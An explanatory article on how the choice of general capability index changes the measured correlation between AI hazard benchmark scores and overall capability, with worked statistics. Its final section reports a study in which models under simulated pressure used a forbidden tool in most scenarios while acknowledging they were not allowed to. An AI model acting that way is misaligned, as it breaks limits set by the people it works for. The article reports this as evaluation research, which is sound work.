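# How the choice of general capability index changes the measured link between AI hazard scores and overall capability

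## Hazard scores, capability indices and the correlation between them

Companies that build large language models test them for useful skills and for dangerous ones, such as breaking into a server or helping someone grow a virus. A *hazard score* is a model's result on a test for dangerous skills, signed so that higher means more hazardous. A *general capability index* is a single number meant to summarise a model's overall ability. Researchers often ask how closely hazard scores follow general ability, and they usually answer with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together.

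A researcher with one hazard score for each of thirty models can plot those scores against several measures of general capability, such as the amount of computing that went into each model, an exam score, or an average of many exam scores. These measures do not all rank the models in the same order, so the correlation between hazard and capability can be stronger or weaker depending on which one the researcher picks.

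### Three tests of dangerous skill

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice exam in hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe an original version with 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Publishing questions about how to make weapons would be dangerous, so the exam covers precursors and components of that knowledge. As a check on this approach, the team held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, which supports using the public questions as a proxy, though two models are only weak evidence.

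According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental problem, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work, and 322 remained after peer review and a trial in which non-experts tried to answer them by searching the web. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version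 of GPT-5.5, which beat every expert who had taken the test.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider this test much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often seem to them like science-quiz questions. They also found WMDP largely *saturated* by June 2025, meaning that the best models all scored so close to the maximum that their results could barely be distinguished. But even the virology test covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial work, and SecureBio warns that it "does not measure hazardousness per se".

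*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's hacking ability on 40 professional-level tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, organisers hide a secret string (the flag) behind a deliberately flawed system and teams race to extract it. The model types commands into a Linux environment and reads the output. It scores 1 on a task if it produces the flag and 0 otherwise. The difficulty rating for each task is the fastest human team's time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test.

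A hazard score can also combine several tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, including Cybench, into an index called the Cyber ECI. SecureBio uses the same method for its Bio Capabilities Index.

Models sometimes refuse to answer questions, which affects any of these scores. On a related test about especially dangerous human pathogens, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If refusals count as wrong answers, a highly skilled model can rank near the bottom. SecureBio therefore also reports scores on only the questions each model answered, though for Opus 4 that leaves less than a tenth of the test.

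### Candidates for the horizontal axis

General capability indices come in four families. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, so it does not account for how well the developers used that compute. A *single benchmark* is one test of general ability, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. A *principal-component score* is a weighted sum of many benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture the most variation among models. *Fitted aggregates* include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI produces by fitting an item response model to many benchmarks. This statistical model estimates the AI models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together on one scale.

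### Five invented models

The statistics are easiest to follow in an example small enough to work by hand. The table below gives an index score and a hazard score for each of five made-up models. The last two columns show the results of the calculation.

| Model | Index | Hazard score | Predicted hazard score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| B | 120 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
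| C | 130 | 56 | 50 | +6 |
| D | 140 | 46 | 60 | −14 |
| E | 150 | 78 | 70 | +8 |

The average index score is 130 and the average hazard score is 50. Subtracting these averages gives −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 for the index and −18, −12, 6, −4, 28 for the hazard scores. The row-by-row products of these differences add up to 360 + 120 + 0 − 40 + 560 = 1,000. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for the index and 1,304 for the hazard scores. These three sums determine every result except the rank correlation.

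- The *regression slope* is the rise in hazard score that goes with one extra point of index, along the best-fitting straight line. Here it is 1,000 / 1,000 = 1.
- *Pearson correlation* measures how tightly the points hug that line, whatever the units: 1,000 / √(1,000 × 1,304) ≈ 0.88.
- *R-squared* is the square of the Pearson correlation, about 0.77. It gives the share of the variation in hazard scores that the line accounts for.
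- A *residual* is the difference between a model's hazard score and the score its index predicts. Model D should score 60 and actually scores 46, so its residual is −14.
- *Rank correlation* (Spearman's coefficient) ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the order of the models. C and D have swapped places, so each is one rank out. The formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of models. That gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

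Slope and correlation are easy to confuse, but correlation measures how predictable the hazard score is, not how steeply it rises with ability. If model E had scored 98 on the hazard test instead of 78, the slope would increase from 1 to 1.4, while the Pearson correlation would fall slightly, to 0.85, and the rank correlation would not change.

Changing the capability index can change the correlation even when the models and their hazard scores stay the same. If a different index gives C a score of 140 and D a score of 130, a modest disagreement about two mid-ranked models, the rank correlation rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and the Pearson correlation from 0.88 to 0.96. Model D, which had seemed to have an oddly low hazard score for its capability, now has a residual of only −4.

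Five models are also far too few to make such a correlation reliable. Of the 120 possible orders for five hazard scores, ten give a rank correlation of at least 0.90 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in twelve. Published tables are often not much bigger. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compares twelve models and notes that a rank correlation at that size must reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. It reports a correlation of 0.557 between models' knowledge scores and their defence scores, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.88, which is consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one.

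### Scores that point the other way

Some papers report safety scores in which a model that does worse on a test of dangerous capability gets a higher score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability, does this and reports a rank correlation of −87.5% between WMDP biosecurity and a principal-component score. If higher scores meant greater hazard, the correlation would be +0.875. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise plots a "safety score" that is the average error rate on two tests of biology protocols, so the most skilled models are lowest on the graph.

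Reversing a score's direction flips the sign of the correlation, the slope and every residual, but does not change R-squared. For all correlations here, higher scores mean greater hazard unless the text notes otherwise.

Changing the sign is not enough to make some results comparable, however. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a popular public rating of chatbots. That safety score is 100 minus a measure of how inclined a model is to do dangerous things, not how skilled it is at them, so the 0.10 correlation is not evidence against the 0.875 for WMDP.

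### What a high correlation can support

People use a high correlation to support three claims that need very different amounts of evidence: that hazard rises with general ability, that the hazard test measures only general ability, and that training cannot separate the two skills.

A correlation across models is the right kind of evidence for the claim that hazard rises with general ability, and there is plenty of it. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues examined, the rank correlations between general capability and hazard, scored so that higher means more hazardous, were 0.875 for WMDP's biosecurity questions, 0.860 for cybersecurity and 0.811 for chemistry. The trend over time also fits the claim. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the top score on the text-only virology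 questions more than quadrupled over that period of rapid general progress.

Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability "likely measures capabilities" under another name. As a yardstick, they cite the correlation of 0.815 between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, the American college entrance exams. Two of the three WMDP subjects correlate more strongly than that with general capability. Ren and colleagues do not apply the argument to WMDP, because on their scale its correlation is negative and a developer cannot improve the safety score just by building a more capable model. That is fair for their purpose. But reversing the scale changes only the sign of the correlation, so someone else could easily use the same argument to claim that WMDP measures nothing but general ability.

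A rank correlation of 0.875 between WMDP scores and the capability index is weak evidence that the two measure the same skill. Squaring 0.875 gives about 0.77, so the index doesn't account for nearly a quarter of the variation in the models' WMDP ranks. Some of that remainder is measurement noise and some may be specific hazardous knowledge, but the correlation alone isn't enough to work out how much is due to each. Even a perfect correlation would not prove that two tests measure one skill. For example, models probably improve at both French and chemistry as developers train them on more text, though these are different skills.

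Hazard scores rise with general ability among the models that people have chosen to build, mostly with similar methods and on similar data. This correlation does not show that training cannot separate the two skills. Finding out whether someone could build a different sort of model requires an intervention. Li and colleagues tried one and pushed two models' WMDP scores most of the way down to chance, with a small drop in MMLU.

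The invented table shows that the correlation can stay high even when one model's hazardous knowledge has been removed. Suppose model D sits 14 points below the line because its developers deliberately removed that knowledge. The rank correlation across the five models is still 0.90. In a table of thirty models, one such case could be indistinguishable from the ordinary scatter. A low correlation, in turn, does not prove that the skills are separable, since a noisy test or a few models that refuse to answer will also lower it.

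The cause of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, for example, is disputed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and that the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) argues instead that targeted training probably explains most of the jump. Either account would put the model in the top right-hand corner of the graph. Targeted training should also push it above the line, so its residual is some evidence on the question, provided that the index measures general ability reasonably well.

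The same problem faces anyone who wants models that are strong at research and weak at dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of a model from April 2026, mentions experiments during training to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, while the model improved on its predecessor across a range of other benchmarks. An outsider could check whether the experiments worked by using the model's residual to see if it is worse at hacking than other models of the same general ability. Comparing it with Mythos Preview alone would not be enough, because Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as less capable in general too. The result can depend on the index. In the invented table, model D's residual was −14 on one index and −4 on the other, so a developer who had tried to suppress a dangerous skill would appear successful on the first index but would have very little to show on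 the second.

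## Training compute as the index

A researcher can plot training compute on the horizontal axis without testing any model. For an ordinary language model, the researcher can estimate compute from just the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) the model processed in training.

The rule is 6 × parameters × tokens. When the model predicts a token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is 6. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens:

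6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI also estimates this model's compute from the hardware. Meta used 1,720,320 chip-hours, each chip can do about 312 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumes that the chips ran at 40% of that speed. This gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations, within 10% of the first estimate. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the rule should count only the active parameters, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods.

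Researchers usually put compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) give the empirical reason in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They studied families of open models, each trained by one developer at different sizes with the same recipe. Within a family, the general capability score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R-squared above 0.9. On a linear scale, the small models would cluster at the left, and one or two very large models would largely determine the Pearson correlation. The rank correlation is the same on both scales.

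The main advantage of compute is that it contains no test questions, so it cannot overlap with a hazard test. WMDP and MMLU are both multiple-choice exams with biology questions, so skill at such exams would raise a model's score on both and strengthen the correlation between them. Compute also doesn't change if a model refuses to answer or if the test answers leaked into its training data.

### What the same compute buys in different years

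Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then described capability with the equation

C = k log F + b

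where F is training compute (with a natural logarithm), k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. From three families of Llama models they estimated k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

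At that rate, a developer using a fixed amount of compute would get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in about three and a half years. Ho and colleagues also roughly convert capability into the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that conversion, models trained with the same amount of compute can handle tasks three times as long as the year before.

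An invented example shows what this does to hazard scores. Two developers each spend 10²⁵ FLOP, one in 2023 and one in 2025. The first model has a capability of 1.6, and two years of better methods put the second at about 2.2. Both take a hacking test, and Ho and colleagues' formula for benchmark scores gives the result:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here D is the difficulty of the test and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. With D at 1.9 and α at 3, the 2023 model scores 29% and the 2025 model scores 71%. Both were trained with the same compute, so an index based on compute predicts the same score for both. If that prediction is 50%, the residuals are −21 and +21 percentage points. Both models score exactly what their general ability predicts, but the residuals make it look as if the first developer had suppressed hacking skill and the second had trained for it. To reach 71%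 with 2023 methods, the first developer would have needed about 35 times as much compute.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimated yearly saving in compute ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50, and the estimated yearly gain in capability at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units. In the example, the 2025 model's score could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 89%.

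Algorithmic progress systematically moves newer models up relative to older ones. If the newer models used the same compute or less, this lowers the correlation. If they used more, the points can still lie close to a line, but the line will be too steep. When Ho and colleagues estimated the slope k from all the models with known compute, instead of within families, it rose from 0.168 to 0.22, because the pooled slope mixed the effect of compute with that of better methods.

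Multiplying each model's compute by 6 for every year after some starting date is an unreliable correction for algorithmic progress. The true yearly rate could be anywhere between 1 and 50, so the right multiplier for a two-year gap could be anything from 1 to 2,500. Adding release date to the regression as a second predictor also leaves the rate uncertain. Ho and colleagues tried this and got a saving of about 20 times a year, but they warn that compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

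### Models of the same age

Even models from the same month can differ a lot in how much capability they get from their compute. The compute figures in the table below come from Epoch AI, and the ECI scores come from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116.6 |
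| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 |

DeepSeek-V2 used 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3-8B. By Ho and colleagues' figures, that difference should add little more than one ECI point, yet the two models are nine points apart. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the real gap may be smaller. In a sample with many model families, such differences in efficiency mostly add noise and weaken the correlation. With only two or three families, they can shift a whole group of points, because all the models from one developer may lie above the line.

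The gap between compute and capability can be large at the frontier too. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it used around a fifth of Grok 4's compute for similar performance. Mistaking this difference for a month of algorithmic progress would give a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect the difference arose because Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that the other companies had.

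*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another source of error. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability with little compute of its own. The usual figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so distilled models tend to look too capable, and too hazardous, for their compute. This error always shifts results in the same direction. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, but they note that companies often don't disclose which models are distilled. They think OpenAI's o3, for instance, may be partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

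Reinforcement learning after pretraining causes a bigger problem. *Pretraining* is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Around September 2024 they found reasoning techniques that made the later phase far more productive, so that tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million afterwards, tripling the second sum raises the total by only 2%, which is too small to see on a logarithmic axis. Yet the model improves at least as much as if the developer had spent $600 million on pretraining.

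Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques can cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. It also thinks that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the better model, with an ECI of 150 against 137. Training compute therefore systematically understates the capability of the newest models relative to older ones. This is a problem for interpreting hazard scores because the newest models also tend to be the most hazardous.

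Ordinary post-training can also change a hazard score, though usually by less. Tulu-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, so their training compute is nearly the same. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tested both on WMDP's biology questions, where Tulu scored 69.6% and Llama 72.4%. On a stricter subset that hides the answer options, Tulu scored higher, with 49.8% to Llama's 46.3%. Differences like these are best treated as noise.

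Finally, training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies, and the tester sets the limit. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4 had a limit of 16,000 tokens and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000, and their capability scores were almost equal. More thinking time can raise a hazard score while training compute stays the same. If testers choose limits haphazardly, they add noise to the measured link between hazard scores and training compute. The models that can make good use of a long limit are also nearly all recent, so recent models' hazard scores shift upward relative to their training compute.

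### Undisclosed compute

The rule of 6 cannot be applied if the developer publishes neither number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI's database, which covers AI models of every kind and age, has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%.

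For large closed models, a more useful source is Epoch AI's list of 33 models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025. Sixteen of them are language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eleven of the sixteen have a compute estimate, and Epoch rates none of these estimates as high-precision. Four of the eight released in 2025 have no estimate (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so a study that needs compute figures has to leave out some of the models that matter most for hazard.

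Some of the estimates also lack the main advantage of compute, which is that it doesn't depend on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI lacks training details for a closed model, it sometimes estimates compute from the model's test results. It fits a curve of benchmark score against compute for models where it knows both, then reads off the compute that would produce the closed model's scores. It did this for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, among others. The resulting figure is in effect a benchmark score converted to units of compute, and the benchmarks behind it include MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. If a researcher correlates it with WMDP, overlap between the exams again affects the result. Epoch AI warns that analyses of benchmarks against compute should exclude these estimates, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

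Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The estimate was too high because the model was unusually efficient, and the method attributed the effect of that efficiency to additional compute.

Estimates from training details can be rough too. Epoch AI's 90% confidence bands are within a factor of 3 for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones. Suppose the true compute of the models in a sample has a standard deviation of one power of ten, and every record is "likely". If the errors are random, their standard deviation is 1/1.645, or about 0.61 powers of ten. The share of the variance in recorded compute that is real (its *reliability*) is then 1/(1 + 0.61²), or 0.73. Random error multiplies a correlation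 by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as 0.77, or as 0.67 if every record were "speculative".

### Cause and measure

The best argument for using compute as the index is that it causes capability, whereas a benchmark score only reflects it. A developer decides how much compute to use before the model exists. Ruan and colleagues' model families come close to an experiment, since the recipe stays the same while the compute changes. Regulators can also set a compute threshold in law before anyone has tested a model, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10²⁵ FLOP.

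Training compute increases general ability but can still be a poor measure of it. Suppose that compute affects a hazard score only through general ability, and that the relationships are linear. The correlation between compute and the hazard score is then the correlation between compute and ability multiplied by the correlation between ability and the hazard score. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, compute correlates with the hazard score at only 0.72, and a good measure of ability would correlate with it more strongly.

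Using compute instead of the principal-component score sometimes loses almost nothing. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of their 26 chat models. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness, had a rank correlation of 0.798 with compute and 0.787 with the principal-component score. But their sample suited compute unusually well. The models they name range from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and most came out within about a year of each other, so differences in compute could outweigh a year of algorithmic progress. Among the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026, compute varies much less, post-training matters much more, and many compute figures are missing.

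## A single benchmark as the index

A score on one well-known exam is often the easiest index to get, especially for a closed model whose developer publishes no compute figures. A popular choice is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. At most one of three non-experts answered each question correctly. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 138 scores on its *GPQA Diamond* results page, from 27% to 95%. The questions are public, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. Developers' own scores can usually be used too. Epoch AI compared them with its own runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely.

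A single exam, though, can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Its scores also contain random error, and its subject matter is closer to some hazards than to others.

### Floors and ceilings

Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much better. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. In both cases, models of different ability get the same index value.

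The best models have reached the ceiling of GPQA Diamond. The table lists Vals AI's scores alongside Epoch AI's ECI scores, which draw on many benchmarks.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 53.8% | 129.4 |
| o1 | 73.2% | 142.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 92.7% | 147.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.4% | 154.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 162.5 |

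The ECI rises by 13 points from GPT-4o to o1, and the GPQA score rises by 19 percentage points, or about 38 questions. The ECI rises by almost 15 points from MiniMax-M3 to Claude Fable 5, but the GPQA score rises by just one question.

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 have the same GPQA score. On the ECI they are 7.5 points apart, which is about half a year of progress at the recent pace of leading models, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. With GPQA as the index, both models would have the same predicted hacking score. Any gap in their actual hacking scores that came from general ability would then look like the result of training for or against hacking, as with the two invented models that had equal training compute.

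Among eleven models that scored above 92.5% on GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation between that score and the ECI is only about 0.40, even though GPQA Diamond is one of the ECI's components. These models are close in ability, which would weaken any correlation, but a researcher who studies only the newest models faces the same problem.

Many other benchmarks are in a similar state. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) measured how saturated 60 of them are. Its saturation score is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap (the typical size of a chance difference). A score near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

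By this formula, the top five models on Vals AI's list, which score from 95.5% down to 93.9%, give about 0.97. That number depends on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the analysis. Counting all 198 questions gives 0.64. Even then, the gap of 1.5 percentage points between the first and fifth models is far below the 4.4 points needed to distinguish two such models with 95% confidence.

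Saturation also leads to missing data. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a maths test. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. A researcher can switch to a harder benchmark, but then the older and smaller models have similarly low scores.

### Measurement error

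If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For a model that gets 75% on 198 questions, that is 3.1 percentage points.

How a benchmark is run can change a model's score more than chance does. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Vals AI gives Mistral Medium 3.5, a model from April 2026, a score of 35%, well below the 50% of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model whose ECI is 15 points lower. Vals AI's marking program looks for the answer in a fixed wording, so Mistral's model may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to use that wording.

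Random error makes a benchmark a less precise measure of ability near the ceiling. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a benchmark score s is an S-shaped curve of ability, with a slope proportional to s(1 − s). A small gain in ability therefore moves a score of 95% only about a fifth as far as a score of 50%. The standard error shrinks less, to a little under half its size at 50%, so the benchmark measures ability less than half as precisely at 95%. Researchers sometimes straighten the curve with the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the top scores but also magnifies their errors.

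An exam's reliability depends on the sample of models as well as on the exam. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a standard error of 3, error makes up 9/225 of the variance and the reliability is 0.96. In a group of similar models, with a standard deviation of 5 points and the same standard error, error makes up 9/25 of the variance and the reliability is 0.64.

The *attenuation formula* extends the square-root rule for noisy compute estimates to cover noise in both the index and the hazard score:

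observed correlation = true correlation × √(index reliability × hazard reliability)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 and the hazard test has a reliability of 0.9. The result then depends on the index:

- With an index reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.66.
- With an index reliability of 0.95, it is 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.83.

R-squared rises from 0.44 to 0.69, even though the models and the hazard test are the same. A noisy benchmark can therefore make a dangerous skill look much more independent of general ability than it is.

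The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. According to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), it is then exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation. Errors may not be independent when one tester runs both benchmarks. For example, if a model formats its answers incorrectly on both GPQA and WMDP, both scores fall, which can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. A score ceiling isn't random noise either, so the formula doesn't fully describe saturation.

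With only a dozen or so models, it is safer to report the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities than a single corrected number. The correction runs the formula backwards, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, and it can give impossible values. If the observed correlation is 0.75 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 1.02. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the correction to two measures used to rate training images, separately for each of 100 image classes, and got a result beyond 1 or −1 in 70 of them. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, offers a more conservative way to calculate the uncertainty in small samples.

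### Subject matter

Benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, tend to agree more closely than benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them.

A simple model shows how a benchmark's field affects its correlation with hazard scores. Suppose every test score, in standardised units, is 0.8 times general ability plus 0.4 times skill in the test's field, plus a remainder unrelated to any other test. If the field skills are independent of general ability and of each other, two tests in different fields correlate at 0.8², or 0.64. Two tests in the same field correlate at 0.64 + 0.4², or 0.80. A science exam like GPQA would then correlate more strongly with a biology hazard score than with a hacking hazard score, even if both depended equally on general ability. With a coding exam as the index, the order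 would probably reverse.

Developers also prioritise different skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the main pattern left in benchmark results after removing general capability is a skill profile common in Claude models, which are strong at coding but weaker at maths and vision. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If a researcher used that benchmark as the index for a biology hazard, Claude models would tend to have lower hazard scores than the index predicted, and Gemini models higher ones, even without any safety work aimed at that hazard.

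### Predicting time horizons

Ho and colleagues also tested how well single benchmarks and their aggregate capability score predict time horizons, an outside measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. The software and research tasks range from one second to 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon can stand in for a hazard score here because a model that can work alone for longer could also do more harm unsupervised, though it measures autonomy rather than hacking or biology.

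Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models in METR's data and fitted a straight line from capability score (C) to the logarithm of the time horizon. The result was horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. They then used the line to predict the time horizons of the other 40%. Holding some models back matters because a line usually fits the points used to determine it better than it fits new ones.

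On held-out models, R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared distances of the actual values from their average. It is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing that average for every model. Suppose three held-out models have log horizons of 2, 4 and 6. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 give an R-squared of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, while predictions of 5, 4 and 3 give 1 − 18/8 = −1.25.

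The aggregate reached an R-squared of 0.85, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75 after a logit transformation. Of the study's 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few for the analysis. The median R-squared for the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, a broad benchmark of general ability, had negative R-squared values. The result for SWE-bench Verified is surprising because METR's tasks are also largely about software, but a similar subject evidently doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

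FrontierMath had an R-squared of 0.97, but on only about ten models. A 60/40 split leaves about four of them to test the line. Even if the true R-squared were 0.75, a random sample of four would show a squared correlation of 0.97 or more about 13% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. With 18 benchmarks, a few are likely to score high by chance. Six of the 18 beat the aggregate, each with at most 13 models.

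The aggregate's lead over GPQA Diamond is also uncertain, because it comes from about ten test models and one random split. The median of 0.62 is better evidence that a typical single benchmark predicts less well than the aggregate, although many of the results it summarizes also come from very few models.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even better fit, with an R-squared above 0.99 for Anthropic's own version of the ECI. But that R-squared measures how well the line fits known results, not how well it predicts held-out models. The same line predicts a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is beyond the longest task in METR's updated set, at 30 hours, and hazard tests can have ceilings too.

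### Ability and willingness

A score can also have a low correlation with general capability because it measures willingness to do harm, not ability. The safety score in *PropensityBench*, for example, had a correlation of only about 0.10 with chatbot ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. *PropensityBench* tested 12 models in simulated workplaces. Each scenario offers a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the model is told that either would complete the task. The safe tool always returns an error, while a series of messages puts the model under growing pressure to finish. The safety score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model never uses the forbidden tool.

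The forbidden tool needs no inputs, so a weak model can use it as easily as a strong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79% of scenarios, the much smaller Qwen 3 8B in 75%, and o3 in 11%. When asked, the models almost always answered that they were not allowed to use it.

Random error in the safety scores does not explain the low correlation. Repeated runs usually differ by about a percentage point or less, while the models differ by up to 68 points, so the scores' reliability is close to 1. The scores do depend heavily on wording, though. o4-mini's rate rose from 16% to 59% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name.

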